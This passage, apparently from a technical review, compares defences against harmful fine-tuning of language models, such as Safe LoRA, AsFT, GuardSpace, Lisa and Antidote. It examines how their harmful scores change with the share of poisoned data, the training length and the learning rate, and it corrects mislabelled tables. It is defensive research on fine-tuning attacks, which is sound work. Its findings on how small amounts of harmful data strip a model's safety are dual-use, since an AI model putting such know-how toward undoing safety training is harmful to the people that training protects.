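| Lisa, from the aligned model | 14.4 / 20.0 | 16.0 / 20.6 | 16.0 / 19.4 | 21.6 / 19.8 | 23.6 / 24.4 | 18.3 / 20.8 |
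| Safe LoRA | 8.8 / 24.6 | 22.8 / 22.6 | 36.0 / 23.6 | 33.2 / 24.2 | 40.8 / 24.0 | 28.3 / 23.8 |
| AsFT | 2.4 / 23.2 | 7.2 / 24.2 | 14.4 / 26.0 | 15.8 / 23.2 | 20.8 / 24.8 | 12.1 / 24.3 |
| GuardSpace | 2.8 / 26.0 | 1.2 / 28.6 | 3.6 / 28.0 | 2.8 / 22.4 | 2.4 / 24.4 | 2.6 / 25.9 |

On GSM8K, both constraints have a lower HS than Safe LoRA at every ratio. AsFT's HS is lower than Safe LoRA's by 15.6, 21.6, 17.4 and 20.0 points at the four ratios above zero. Treated as four separate trials, these differences average 18.7 points with a standard error of 1.3, compared with 3.2 points and a standard error of 3.7 on AGNEWS. The GSM8K result therefore doesn't depend on any single ratio, although the baseline scores at p = 0.10 also appear in the AsFT paper.

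Safe LoRA barely improved safety at p = 0.15, where its HS was 0.8 points below plain LoRA's. The ranking of Safe LoRA and Lisa depends on the task. On one task, Lisa had a lower HS at every ratio above zero, but on AGNEWS its HS was higher at 5%, 10% and 15% and tied at 20%.

Again assuming 250 prompts, GuardSpace gave three to nine unsafe answers at every ratio, with no upward trend. Its accuracy advantage was less consistent: it solved the most problems on clean data and with 5% or 10% harmful data, but at 15% it solved fewer than Safe LoRA or AsFT. With about 500 test problems, most of these accuracy gaps could be due to chance.

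### Safe LoRA on clean data

On clean data, Safe LoRA has the same HS and FA as plain fine-tuning in both tables. Even a light projection would normally change a few answers, so either Safe LoRA's threshold selected no layers or someone copied the plain LoRA scores into its row. Zhang, Yang and colleagues list 40 projected layers as their setting, which would be hard to reconcile with an unchanged model.

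The clean-data results therefore don't test repair. This hardly matters on AGNEWS, where plain fine-tuning left HS unchanged at 2.4. On GSM8K, plain fine-tuning raised HS from 2.4 to 8.8, so there was damage to repair, and AsFT, at 2.4, outperformed what was in effect an unrepaired model. Djuhera and colleagues did test Safe LoRA on Llama-2 after benign training on GSM8K, and it reversed 77% of the damage.

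### Variation between training runs

Plain LoRA's HS on GSM8K rises to 56.0 at p = 0.10, drops to 34.0 at 0.15 and climbs back to 60.0 at 0.20. The drop is likely due to variation between training runs, such as which harmful examples the model saw and in what order. Adding harmful examples is unlikely to have made the model safer, and 22 points is about five standard errors, too large a drop for the choice of test prompts to explain.

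*Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that Antidote's harmful score varied widely. Across four data settings, the mean ranged from 12.9 to 37.1 and the standard deviation from 7.6 to 15.4 points, while the standard deviation of accuracy never exceeded 1.1. A second row for Antidote, apparently from runs in which a classifier first filtered the training data, shows harmful scores of 1.2 to 1.5 and standard deviations of at most 0.2. If that reading is right, nearly all the variation came from the harmful examples, and filtering them out improved safety far more than the repair did.

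The AsFT and GuardSpace tables give no standard deviations. If Safe LoRA varies as much as Antidote, its HS of 20.0 on AGNEWS could be one bad run, and AsFT's lower average depends on that score. The GSM8K gap is more trustworthy because it is about the same size at four ratios.

### Why a penalty weakens as p rises

The one-weight example of AsFT's penalty also helps to explain these curves. Suppose now that only the harmful examples, a share p of the data, reward moving the weight towards w*. The curvature h then shrinks to ph. Plain fine-tuning still reaches w* eventually for any p above zero, but the penalty stops the weight at

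w = w* · ph/(ph + 2λ).

With h = 20 and λ = 1, the weight w moves 33% of the way to w* at p = 0.05, 50% at p = 0.10 and 67% at p = 0.20. A fixed penalty therefore restrains the weight less as the harmful share grows. A hard projector that blocks updates in this direction holds w at zero for any p. A repair that multiplies the finished update by a constant keeps the same fraction of w* at every p, so its results should vary with p in the same way as plain fine-tuning's.

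As the share of harmful data grows, the GSM8K score for AsFT, which uses a penalty, climbs from 2.4 to 20.8, while the score for GuardSpace, which uses a projector, stays roughly flat. Safe LoRA's score roughly rises and falls with plain LoRA's. The optimiser could in principle have learned the harmful answers through the directions that GuardSpace leaves open, but there is no sign that it did with up to 20% harmful data.

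Plain fine-tuning also does a lot of damage when only a small share of the data is harmful, as the example predicts. Goel and colleagues mixed between 1% and 9% harmful data into Alpaca and found high attack success rates in all five models, even at the lowest ratios. Adaptive regularisation, their training-time defence, reduced the rates substantially with little effect on task performance.

Methods that adjust their correction at each training step should cope better than a fixed penalty, since the correction grows with the harmful data's influence. SafeGrad is one such method. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), the paper that introduced it, reports that SafeGrad had the lowest harmful score (HS) at every harmful-data ratio tested except 0.05, while SafeInstr and Lisa got sharply worse as the ratio rose.

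Lisa still held up better than no defence in *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defences. As the share of harmful data rose from zero to 30%, the highest tested, the attack success rate on AdvBench rose from 17% to 49% with Lisa and from 13% to over 62% with plain LoRA. Lisa also started out worse than plain LoRA and ended up better on GSM8K. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly moved for either method, so a provider who checked only general ability would have missed the damage. In the *Antibody* paper's tests with 5% to 25% harmful data, Lisa came second to Antibody, with an HS 3.3 points higher and an accuracy 5.7 points lower.

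### Antidote's ratios and a mislabelled survey table

A table in Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, seems to offer a broader comparison. It lists ten methods, including Antidote, Lisa and LDIFS, at harmful ratios of 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Wang and Luan say the experiments use 1,000 fine-tuning examples by default.

At least three of the survey's rows are not new experiments. The scores for Lisa, LDIFS and Antidote at p = 0.1 match, on both HS and accuracy, the SST-2 results that the Antidote paper reports for p = 0.2 with 5,000 examples. The survey mislabels the other ratios too. Lisa's last three harmful scores average 68.4 and Antidote's average 63.4, the same averages that the Antidote paper reports for ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, but the survey labels these results 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

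The table also seems to combine two sets of experiments. The accuracies in its first six rows are multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests 500 test items, while those in the last four fit a test set of 872. The first six rows probably come from the paper that introduced Vaccine, whose attack setting the survey follows. Comparing the two groups is misleading because their training data differ. Vaccine's HS of 56.6 in the last column looks better than Antidote's 64.5, but the Antidote model trained on 50% harmful data and probably on five times as many examples. Two of the printed averages are also wrong, including VLGuard's average HS, which should be 52.3 instead of 60.2.

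With the labels corrected, the rows still show how Antidote compares with two training-time defences as p rises. The second ratio is presumably 0.05:

| Method | Clean | p = 0.05 | p = 0.10 | p = 0.20 | p = 0.50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lisa | 53.0 / 93.9 | 60.9 / 93.7 | 64.8 / 93.6 | 68.2 / 93.2 | 72.1 / 91.2 |
| LDIFS | 51.7 / 93.5 | 67.7 / 93.2 | 68.8 / 93.7 | 72.3 / 93.2 | 71.8 / 94.0 |
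| Antidote | 52.9 / 93.6 | 61.2 / 93.5 | 61.2 / 93.1 | 64.6 / 93.4 | 64.5 / 91.7 |

Antidote and Lisa have level HS on clean data and at 5% harmful data. Antidote's HS is 3.6 points lower at 10% and 20%, and 7.6 points lower at 50%. Lisa's HS rises steadily, which is what a fixed penalty would produce. In this paper, the repair method (Antidote) does better relative to the constraint (Lisa) as the harmful share grows, whereas on AGNEWS the repair method Safe LoRA fell behind the constraint AsFT at the highest ratio. These results don't support a general rule that high ratios favour one kind of method.

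### Half or more of the data harmful

Yang and colleagues also write that AsFT remained safe and effective with up to 60% harmful data. Their main text gives no scores for these runs, so the claim adds little to the comparison with Safe LoRA.

In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) used p = 0.5 for their main experiments. They trained three Llama and Qwen models on 5,000 safe BeaverTails answers, then fine-tuned them on the poisoned tasks for 20 epochs, with three random seeds. They report that their method, a training-time constraint, consistently outperformed the earlier defences they tested.

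Entesari and Fazlyab's constraint limits how many safety examples get worse during fine-tuning. The model's loss on the safe answer may rise by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of the examples. They argue that a limit on the average rise can hide serious failures. If the loss rises by 2 on five examples out of 100 and stays the same on the rest, the average rise is only 0.1.

In practice, though, their method does limit an average. Gradient descent can't work with a count, so they replace each violation with max(1 + β(Δ − τ), 0), where τ = 0.1 and β = 10. For those values the expression simplifies to max(10Δ, 0), and the constraint becomes

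average of max(Δ, 0) ≤ 0.005.

This is strict enough to guarantee the 5% limit on the safety examples, and improvements on some examples can't offset losses on others. But a badly damaged example counts only for its share of the average. The method's results may come from the strictness of the limit and from the 5,000 safety examples, which neither AsFT nor Safe LoRA requires.

### Different kinds of harmful data

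The source of the harmful examples can matter as much as their share. Yang and colleagues held p at 0.10 on AGNEWS and drew the harmful examples from four datasets, including their default set, which they call "Harmful":

| Method | "Harmful" | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HarmBench | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain LoRA | 17.6 / 84.3 | 11.2 / 83.9 | 37.2 / 84.9 | 5.2 / 82.7 | 17.8 / 84.0 |
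| SafeInstr | 16.8 / 84.3 | 4.4 / 84.4 | 21.6 / 83.2 | 2.4 / 83.2 | 11.3 / 83.8 |
| Safe LoRA | 5.6 / 81.2 | 4.0 / 82.3 | 18.8 / 82.6 | 2.0 / 81.7 | 7.6 / 82.0 |
| AsFT | 4.0 / 84.3 | 1.6 / 83.7 | 14.4 / 82.9 | 2.4 / 83.4 | 5.6 / 83.6 |

Plain LoRA's HS ranges from 5.2 with HarmBench to 37.2 with BeaverTails. This spread is about as wide as that between 5% and 20% harmful data in the earlier AGNEWS results. AsFT has a lower HS than Safe LoRA on three of the four datasets, but no single gap is large enough to rule out chance.

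Yang and colleagues report an average HS of 6.7 for AsFT, but its four scores average 5.6. The other averages in the table are correct. One score printed 4.4 points too low would explain the difference. If it is the BeaverTails score, AsFT and Safe LoRA tie on that dataset at 18.8. Yang and colleagues also write that Safe LoRA had the lowest HS, which neither average supports. AsFT's accuracy lead of 1.6 points doesn't depend on this error.

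Chen and colleagues tested four kinds of harmful data on SPARD and several other defences, with harmful examples equal to 10% of the task data. Two kinds came from BeaverTails and from LatHarmful, which cites the same source as Yang and colleagues' default set. For the other two, they had a language model rewrite the BeaverTails questions as instructions and the LatHarmful instructions as questions. The table gives attack success rates after training on GSM8K, first for Qwen-2.5-7B and then for Llama-3.2-3B:

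| Method | BeaverTails | BeaverTails, rewritten | LatHarmful | LatHarmful, rewritten | GSM8K accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 25.8 / 41.8 | 36.1 / 52.2 | 7.9 / 16.4 | 6.5 / 12.0 | 77.7 / 62.3 |
| Plain LoRA | 83.6 / 87.2 | 79.5 / 79.5 | 91.9 / 99.0 | 96.7 / 99.8 | 86.8 / 72.3 |
| SafeInstr | 65.6 / 76.2 | 66.3 / 72.5 | 76.8 / 90.1 | 85.7 / 89.2 | 86.3 / 72.2 |
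| Lisa | 24.4 / 32.2 | 35.6 / 45.7 | 7.9 / 9.9 | 8.6 / 9.0 | 78.5 / 65.0 |
| SafeGrad | 32.0 / 50.8 | 41.7 / 59.1 | 20.0 / 78.8 | 27.0 / 98.4 | 85.7 / 64.3 |
| SPARD | 10.0 / 13.2 | 12.6 / 14.7 | 7.9 / 11.3 | 7.3 / 9.2 | 85.8 / 71.2 |

BeaverTails did the most damage in the AsFT experiments, but here LatHarmful did more. The test prompts may explain the difference. Chen and colleagues seem to have tested each model on held-out prompts from the same collection as its harmful training data, since even the untouched models score differently from column to column. The fine-tuning task also matters. When they trained Qwen on OpenBookQA for three epochs instead of GSM8K for ten, all four kinds of harmful data raised the attack success rate by a similar 18 to 24 points.

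SafeGrad's results show most clearly that a defence that works on one kind of harmful data may not work on another. Its average HS across harmful ratios was about 4 in its designers' tests. Here, Llama trained with SafeGrad complied with 50.8% of harmful prompts when the harmful data came from BeaverTails, and with 98.4% when it came from the rewritten LatHarmful, almost as many as with no defence. Models trained with Lisa had attack success rates close to or below those of the untouched models on all four kinds of data, but their accuracy was also close to that of the untouched models, so they had learned little of the task. SPARD did well on both measures, helped by safe examples that Chen and colleagues drew from the same four collections. None of these defences repairs the weights after training, so only the four AGNEWS datasets directly test whether the kind of harmful data changes the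 ranking of AsFT and Safe LoRA.

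## What happens with longer training and more data

Fine-tuning jobs differ in length as well as in how much of their data is harmful, but most of the comparisons so far used a single length. In papers that vary it, "longer training" can mean more epochs, more examples or a higher learning rate. These have different effects, and a defence that works under one may fail under another.

### How each one moves the weights

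Training on n examples for E epochs with batches of b takes nE/b steps. The default AsFT job, for example, takes 1,250 steps. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) gives training length in steps, with 300 for its main comparison and 1,000 for some longer runs. With 1,000 examples in batches of 4, those are only 1.2 and 4 epochs.

AdamW, the optimiser in the AsFT and Antidote experiments, typically moves each trained value by no more than about the learning rate η at each step. A value can therefore move a total of at most roughly η times the number of steps. Doubling the epochs, the examples or η doubles this limit. But extra epochs repeat the same harmful examples until the model has memorised them, while extra examples at a fixed harmful ratio add new ones. A higher η only makes each step larger.

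The earlier one-weight example of AsFT's penalty suggests how constraints and repairs should respond to longer training. If the steps are small, the weight after time t (η times the number of steps) is

w(t) = w* · h/(h + 2λ) · (1 − e^(−(h + 2λ)t)).

With the penalty, at h = 0.5 and λ = 1, the weight has moved 18% of the way to w* at t = 1 and levels off at 20% by t = 5. Without the penalty, it has moved 39% at t = 1 and 92% at t = 5. A hard projector still holds the weight at zero. A repair that shrinks the finished update leaves a fixed fraction of the movement, so the amount left grows as training continues. Constraints should therefore do better relative to such a repair as training gets longer, until plain fine-tuning levels off too. This prediction can be tested in deep networks, which may not behave this simply.

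### GuardSpace over eight epochs

Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained adapters with and without GuardSpace's projector and measured the attack success rate on HEx-PHI over epochs 1 to 8. The rate stayed near its lowest level throughout with the projector, but without it the rate rose sharply after six or seven epochs and passed 20%, or more than 66 of the 330 prompts.

By default, the prompts used to build the projector come from a different collection, so the flat curve is evidence that the protection lasts and carries over to new harmful prompts. The stopping point also matters a lot, because the surge came late and a test at epoch five would have made the projector look much less useful. The curve ends before the ten epochs that the paper lists for its baselines.

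However, the comparison is between a constraint and no defence, so it doesn't measure repair. Applying the projector to the unconstrained adapter after each epoch, as in the control proposed earlier, would produce the equivalent curve for repair. If those eight repaired models also stayed near the floor, the projector would protect the model over longer training whether the developer applied it during training or afterwards.

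### Defences that rely on safety data

Zhang, Ma and colleagues followed four other training-time defences for up to 20 epochs. SafeTune mixes safety examples into the customer's data, and Lisa, BEA and DeepAlign use safety examples in the ways described earlier. These are the attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, which started at 1.5%:

| Method | Harmful data: 5 / 10 / 20 epochs | GSM8K: 5 / 10 / 20 epochs |
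| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain fine-tuning | 95.5 / 97.6 / 100.0 | 7.6 / 9.4 / 14.5 |
| SafeTune | 25.4 / 36.3 / 64.7 | 4.5 / 8.4 / 13.5 |
| Lisa | 12.0 / 26.5 / 55.8 | 4.2 / 6.4 / 11.9 |
| BEA | 10.0 / 15.4 / 46.3 | 3.4 / 5.9 / 9.0 |
| DeepAlign | 4.6 / 10.8 / 26.4 | 2.9 / 4.3 / 7.3 |

The pattern was the same for Mistral and Qwen, and for both database code and mathematics. The rate did not fall for any method between five and 20 epochs. Zhang, Ma and colleagues attribute this to the conflict between task and safety gradients, whose effect builds up over many steps. Another possible reason is that the model memorises the safety examples. Their gradient then shrinks to almost nothing, while the harmful examples or the task data may still change the model.

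*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) reports a similar gradual decline in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on GSM8K mixed with harmful AdvBench data. Over successive epochs, the model's confidence in the tokens associated with safe answers fell in parallel with its safety rate on another set of harmful prompts.

At least one training-time defence remains effective under long training. In Goel and colleagues' 20-epoch runs on purely harmful data, adaptive regularisation kept the attack success rate close to where it started, while a penalty of fixed strength gave only partial protection. None of these experiments includes a post-hoc repair, so they show that some constraints weaken, but not that repairs last longer.

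### More examples at the same number of epochs

The AsFT paper does include a repair. Yang and colleagues varied the number of AGNEWS examples from 500 to 2,500, with p = 0.1 and ten epochs. The number of harmful examples therefore rose from 50 to 250 and the number of steps from 625 to 3,125. Each cell gives HS and then FA:

| Method | n = 500 | n = 1,000 | n = 1,500 | n = 2,000 | n = 2,500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
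| Plain LoRA | 12.4 / 82.7 | 17.6 / 84.3 | 14.8 / 84.2 | 16.8 / 84.7 | 12.4 / 84.8 |
| Lisa, from the aligned model | 5.6 / 78.9 | 16.8 / 81.8 | 19.6 / 83.9 | 22.0 / 84.4 | 24.8 / 84.7 |
| Safe LoRA | 2.8 / 81.5 | 5.6 / 81.2 | 5.2 / 80.7 | 8.4 / 82.3 | 8.8 / 81.6 |
| AsFT | 4.0 / 82.8 | 4.0 / 84.3 | 2.4 / 83.9 | 1.6 / 85.3 | 4.0 / 86.0 |
| AsFT without a base model | 5.6 / 83.0 | 9.6 / 84.0 | 8.8 / 83.8 | 12.8 / 85.3 | 8.4 / 85.8 |

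Yang and colleagues write that AsFT consistently had the lowest harmful score, but Safe LoRA's was lower at 500 examples. If the test had 250 prompts, that difference was three answers. With more data, Safe LoRA gave more unsafe answers than AsFT, 21 against 4 at 2,000 examples and 22 against 10 at 2,500. Both gaps are larger than the choice of test prompts would usually produce.

The growing gap fits the prediction that a penalty levels off, but the reason can't be the one in the one-weight example. Plain LoRA had the same HS, 12.4, at 500 and at 2,500 examples, so the damage had not grown. Safe LoRA reversed less of that damage, 96% with the smallest dataset and 36% with the largest, measured against the untouched model's HS of 2.4.

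Safe LoRA's fixed threshold may have selected fewer layers for projection as the updates changed direction. The layers it did not project may also have contained more of the harmful change. Yang and colleagues don't report how many layers Safe LoRA projected at each size, so it is unclear whether a new threshold would have closed the gap. Each score appears to come from a single training run.

The accuracy results favour the constraint more clearly. AsFT's accuracy rose by 3.2 points between the smallest and largest datasets, while Safe LoRA's barely changed. Under AsFT's constraint, the model could use the extra examples to learn the task, whereas Safe LoRA's projection after training seems to have removed most of what those examples added.

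The variant of AsFT for models without a published base checkpoint did less well. Yang and colleagues compare it only with plain LoRA, but its HS was higher than Safe LoRA's at four of the five sizes. This comparison is uneven because Safe LoRA had the base checkpoint in these runs. But Hsu and colleagues got similar results from Safe LoRA with a substitute base model, so a provider without the real one has no clear safety reason to choose the constraint.

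Lisa also acts during training, yet its HS rose from 5.6 to 24.8, twice that of plain LoRA at the largest size. Huang and colleagues found the same rise when they tested Antidote on SST-2 with 20% harmful data:

| Method | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain LoRA | 65.5 / 92.2 | 76.9 / 94.7 | 79.4 / 95.2 |
| Lisa | 52.8 / 26.7 | 52.4 / 33.7 | 68.2 / 93.2 |
| LDIFS | 55.7 / 87.7 | 64.6 / 91.2 | 72.3 / 93.2 |
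| Antidote | 57.0 / 90.0 | 60.7 / 92.4 | 64.6 / 93.4 |

Here the post-hoc repair improved relative to the training-time constraints as the data grew, the opposite of what happened with Safe LoRA and AsFT. In both papers, the older methods had a lower HS than the new one on the smallest set but a higher HS on the largest. Lisa's lead over Antidote with 1,000 examples is also misleading, because Lisa classified only a third of the film reviews correctly, and a model that always gave the same answer would have scored about half.

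### Antidote and the learning rate

Huang and colleagues designed Antidote because they found that existing defences failed with a high learning rate or many epochs. A larger learning rate, they argue, moves the model too far for a penalty to keep it near the aligned one. Pruning acts on the finished weights, so in principle it doesn't matter how the harm arose. They tested this on GSM8K with 5,000 examples, 20% of them harmful, for 20 epochs:

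| Method | η = 10⁻⁷ | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 10⁻⁵ | η = 10⁻⁴ | η = 10⁻³ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain LoRA | 52.8 / 4.3 | 70.3 / 14.0 | 80.1 / 23.1 | 77.8 / 21.9 | 79.8 / 23.3 |
| Lisa | 52.3 / 4.0 | 55.0 / 5.7 | 64.4 / 13.6 | 73.2 / 21.9 | 77.3 / 24.7 |
| LDIFS | 53.2 / 4.0 | 56.1 / 4.8 | 59.0 / 5.4 | 68.5 / 6.1 | 78.5 / 14.1 |
| Antidote | 53.5 / 4.1 | 61.8 / 11.2 | 65.6 / 17.5 | 65.3 / 16.1 | 68.8 / 20.4 |

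As the learning rate increased from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, HS rose by 12.9 points with Lisa and 19.5 with LDIFS, but only by 3.2 with Antidote. Plain LoRA's HS was already about 80 and didn't get any worse over that range, so Antidote was repairing roughly the same amount of damage each time. Between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, where the damage did grow, Antidote's HS rose by 12.1 points, as much as Lisa's. We can therefore infer little from Antidote's flat scores at high learning rates about how well it would work if the damage were still growing.

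Comparing methods at the same learning rate also hides how much each model learned. A fairer comparison asks what HS each alternative would have at Antidote's accuracy. Drawing straight lines between the points in the table gives a rough answer:

| Antidote's learning rate | Accuracy | HS, Antidote | HS, Lisa at that accuracy | HS, plain LoRA at that accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁶ | 11.2 | 61.8 | 61.5 | 65.2 |
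| 10⁻⁴ | 16.1 | 65.3 | 67.1 | 72.6 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 17.5 | 65.6 | 68.5 | 74.1 |
| 10⁻³ | 20.4 | 68.8 | 71.6 | 77.2 |

At matched accuracy, Antidote's lead over Lisa is never more than 3 points, and with 1,000 test prompts a gap of about 4 would be needed to rule out chance. So a provider could get much the same result by using Lisa with a lower learning rate. Both methods do better than plain LoRA with a lower learning rate, which means that neither works only by weakening the fine-tuning. (Lisa has the advantage of 5,000 safety examples, while Antidote uses 2,000 harmful ones.)

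### Antidote over 40 epochs

The epoch test has the same limitation. These are again results on GSM8K:

| Method | 1 epoch | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 40 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain LoRA | 76.5 / 21.0 | 78.9 / 25.8 | 79.9 / 26.5 | 77.8 / 21.9 | 78.7 / 24.6 |
| Lisa | 55.4 / 4.5 | 54.8 / 4.5 | 71.5 / 21.7 | 73.2 / 21.9 | 75.0 / 24.4 |
| LDIFS | 56.7 / 4.9 | 61.5 / 5.0 | 64.9 / 5.7 | 68.5 / 6.1 | 72.4 / 6.1 |
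| Antidote | 61.5 / 13.6 | 66.8 / 17.8 | 66.6 / 19.8 | 65.3 / 16.1 | 63.6 / 13.9 |

Plain LoRA did nearly all its damage in the first epoch, which already contained 1,000 harmful examples, ten times as many as the default AsFT job. Later epochs added little harm for Antidote to repair. Lisa's HS jumped between five and ten epochs, when the model began to learn mathematics, so the model had been safer earlier largely because it was not learning.

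LDIFS is harder to justify, because its HS rose by 15.7 points over the 40 epochs while its accuracy in mathematics rose by only about one point.

Huang and colleagues write that Antidote's HS fell by 6.3 points between 10 and 40 epochs, but the fall in their table is 3.0. Its accuracy fell by 5.9 points over the same period, compared with 1.9 for plain LoRA. The extra training therefore made the pruned model worse at mathematics without making it much safer.

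With the other methods, the models' internal activations on safety examples moved further from those of the aligned model as the learning rate and number of epochs increased, but with Antidote the distance stayed small. Since Antidote starts from the same fine-tuned weights as plain LoRA, pruning must have moved the activations back towards the aligned model. This is the best evidence that Antidote undoes some of the drift, even though most of its effect on HS doesn't depend on finding harmful weights.

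The rising scores for Lisa and LDIFS don't match the prediction that a penalty levels off, but neither method uses the penalty in the one-weight example. LDIFS penalises changes in activations instead of weights. Huang and colleagues describe Lisa's penalty as keeping successive versions of the model close to each other. If the reference point moves with the model, many small permitted changes can add up to a large one.

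### Does AsFT's learning-rate test contradict Antidote's?

Yang and colleagues also varied the learning rate and reported that AsFT kept the harmful score low over a wide range. SafeInstr and BEA worked only within a narrow range, and their harmful scores rose quickly outside it.

The AsFT result is compatible with Antidote's measurements. Both groups found that older training-time defences are sensitive to the learning rate, and Huang and colleagues did not test AsFT. The result contradicts only their broader conclusion that defences acting during training need a low learning rate. The one-weight example predicts this result, because the point where the penalty balances the task doesn't depend on η.

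But Yang and colleagues left Safe LoRA out of this test and plotted the results without giving the exact scores. Their starting model was also much safer than the one in the Antidote tests. AsFT may keep working at learning rates where Lisa fails, but nobody has shown here that it works better than post-hoc repair at those rates.

### Benign training and the choice of checkpoint

Longer training on harmless data can make a model safer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models on tasks with checkable answers and tested them after each of five epochs. They averaged the results over four adapter settings (rank 16 or 64, applied to either the query and value matrices or all linear layers). Harmfulness generally rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell, while task accuracy kept rising in nearly every case.

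By the end, the two models with eight billion parameters were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and Qwen-4B was safer. Only Llama-1B became more harmful on average. Vishnubhotla and colleagues say the cause of the recovery is unclear.

The learning-rate schedule, which rose briefly and then declined linearly, may be part of the explanation. If the rate reached zero at the end of the fifth epoch, as is usual with such schedules, the first two epochs account for 62% of the summed learning rate and the last for only 4%. The model's weights would therefore have been changing fastest when harmfulness peaked and very little by the time the model recovered. A checkpoint from epoch two also differs from a finished two-epoch job, in which the learning rate would already have declined.

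These curves could be consistent with the steady rise that Zhang, Ma and colleagues found on GSM8K. Their first measurement after the start of training was at epoch five, where Vishnubhotla and colleagues stopped, so harmfulness could rise, partly recover and then rise again over a longer run. The two groups also used different prompts and judges, which can change the direction of a trend. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-1B on Alpaca, for instance, the share of harmful answers fell between the first and fifth epochs while the share of requests the model complied with rose.

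Some of the changes in scores between epochs may come from how Llama Guard rates very short replies rather than from changes in safety. Two of the tasks, ARC and BoolQ, require answers of a single letter or word, and the models began to answer harmful prompts the same way. Llama Guard flagged many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The Qwen models' scores on these tasks varied widely between epochs.

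A single checkpoint can therefore make a defence look better or worse than it is. Suppose a constraint slows learning, so the model needs five epochs to reach the accuracy plain LoRA reaches in two. Testing both at epoch two would compare plain LoRA at its most harmful with a constrained model that had not yet learned much. Testing both at epoch five could reverse the ranking. The benefit of a repair similarly depends on how much damage remains at the chosen checkpoint. Experimenters could avoid this problem by comparing methods at the accuracy the customer needs and reporting the whole curve.

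Two runs with the same number of epochs can differ in the number of training steps, because an epoch is longer on a larger dataset. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used 12,750 Alpaca examples, and SaLoRA used about four times as many. At the same batch size, SaLoRA's single epoch had as many steps as almost four of theirs.

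## Results from independent evaluations

Nearly all the results so far come from researchers testing their own method, which almost always came out safest. Four evaluations that did not introduce a defence of their own provide a check on Safe LoRA, Antidote, SaLoRA and Lisa, but none gives written results for both a training-time constraint and a weight-editing repair under the same attack and score.

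### Safe LoRA at the checkpoint a developer would keep

Vishnubhotla and colleagues, at Canada's National Research Council, argue that researchers should choose a checkpoint by its task performance, as a developer would, and only then measure its safety. They fine-tuned four models on each of five benign datasets, using four adapter settings and five epochs, which gave 20 checkpoints for each pairing of model and dataset.

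Four of the datasets have checkable answers: GSM8K, Science10k (science questions with worked reasoning), ARC (school science questions answered with a single letter) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage). The fifth, Alpaca, has no accuracy measure. Llama-Guard-3-8B judged the answers to the 1,840 unsafe prompts.

The only defence they tested was Safe LoRA. They chose it partly because it works on a finished LoRA checkpoint, which makes the two easy to compare. They describe SaLoRA and AsFT but ran neither, so their results can't rank constraints against repairs. In the table, each cell gives the percentage of harmful answers and then task accuracy:

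| Dataset and model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, Llama-1B | 9.4 / 9.7 | 11.2 / 35.8 | 7.2 / 32.7 | 5.7 / 31.1 |
| GSM8K, Llama-8B | 5.1 / 45.9 | 6.9 / 68.5 | 3.2 / 67.8 | 2.5 / 49.7 |
| GSM8K, Qwen-4B | 27.0 / 57.7 | 8.5 / 72.8 | 6.9 / 79.1 | 6.6 / 78.1 |
| GSM8K, Qwen-8B | 6.8 / 44.4 | 7.0 / 76.8 | 5.9 / 81.6 | 5.1 / 71.0 |
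| Science10k, Llama-1B | 9.4 / 26.1 | 10.8 / 55.4 | 8.3 / 47.4 | 6.0 / 46.3 |
| Science10k, Llama-8B | 5.1 / 48.1 | 3.6 / 74.1 | 6.7 / 69.9 | 3.3 / 67.7 |
| Science10k, Qwen-4B | 27.0 / 29.5 | 14.2 / 75.3 | 8.3 / 76.8 | 8.3 / 76.8 |
| Science10k, Qwen-8B | 6.8 / 23.7 | 5.7 / 77.7 | 9.7 / 75.9 | 6.6 / 67.8 |
| ARC, Llama-1B | 9.4 / 19.3 | 10.7 / 68.6 | 4.8 / 67.6 | 3.1 / 63.5 |
| ARC, Llama-8B | 5.1 / 76.4 | 6.5 / 85.6 | 5.2 / 85.6 | 1.8 / 82.8 |
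| ARC, Qwen-4B | 27.0 / 78.2 | 48.7 / 86.9 | 5.8 / 85.9 | 4.5 / 84.8 |
| ARC, Qwen-8B | 6.8 / 86.4 | 35.8 / 91.0 | 18.6 / 91.8 | 18.3 / 91.5 |
| BoolQ, Llama-1B | 9.4 / 42.1 | 17.1 / 87.3 | 17.1 / 86.6 | 12.8 / 85.3 |
| BoolQ, Llama-8B | 5.1 / 72.0 | 7.8 / 90.8 | 10.0 / 90.7 | 7.1 / 90.4 |
| BoolQ, Qwen-4B | 27.0 / 87.2 | 5.2 / 90.1 | 5.2 / 89.9 | 4.5 / 88.0 |
| BoolQ, Qwen-8B | 6.8 / 87.3 | 7.1 / 91.3 | 8.2 / 90.9 | 6.5 / 90.3 |

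The GSM8K result for Llama-8B is the cleanest comparison because the two methods' most accurate checkpoints have almost the same accuracy. Safe LoRA reduced the share of harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2%, or by about 69 answers, and kept 97% of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning.

If Vishnubhotla and colleagues had reported only the safest checkpoint, they would have concluded that Safe LoRA removes nearly all the mathematical skill gained from fine-tuning. That checkpoint solved 49.7% of the problems, barely more than the original model. Its safety advantage, 2.5% unsafe answers against 3.2%, is a difference of about 13 answers and could be due to chance. The choice of checkpoint alone could therefore explain much of the disagreement between earlier papers over how much Safe LoRA reduces accuracy.

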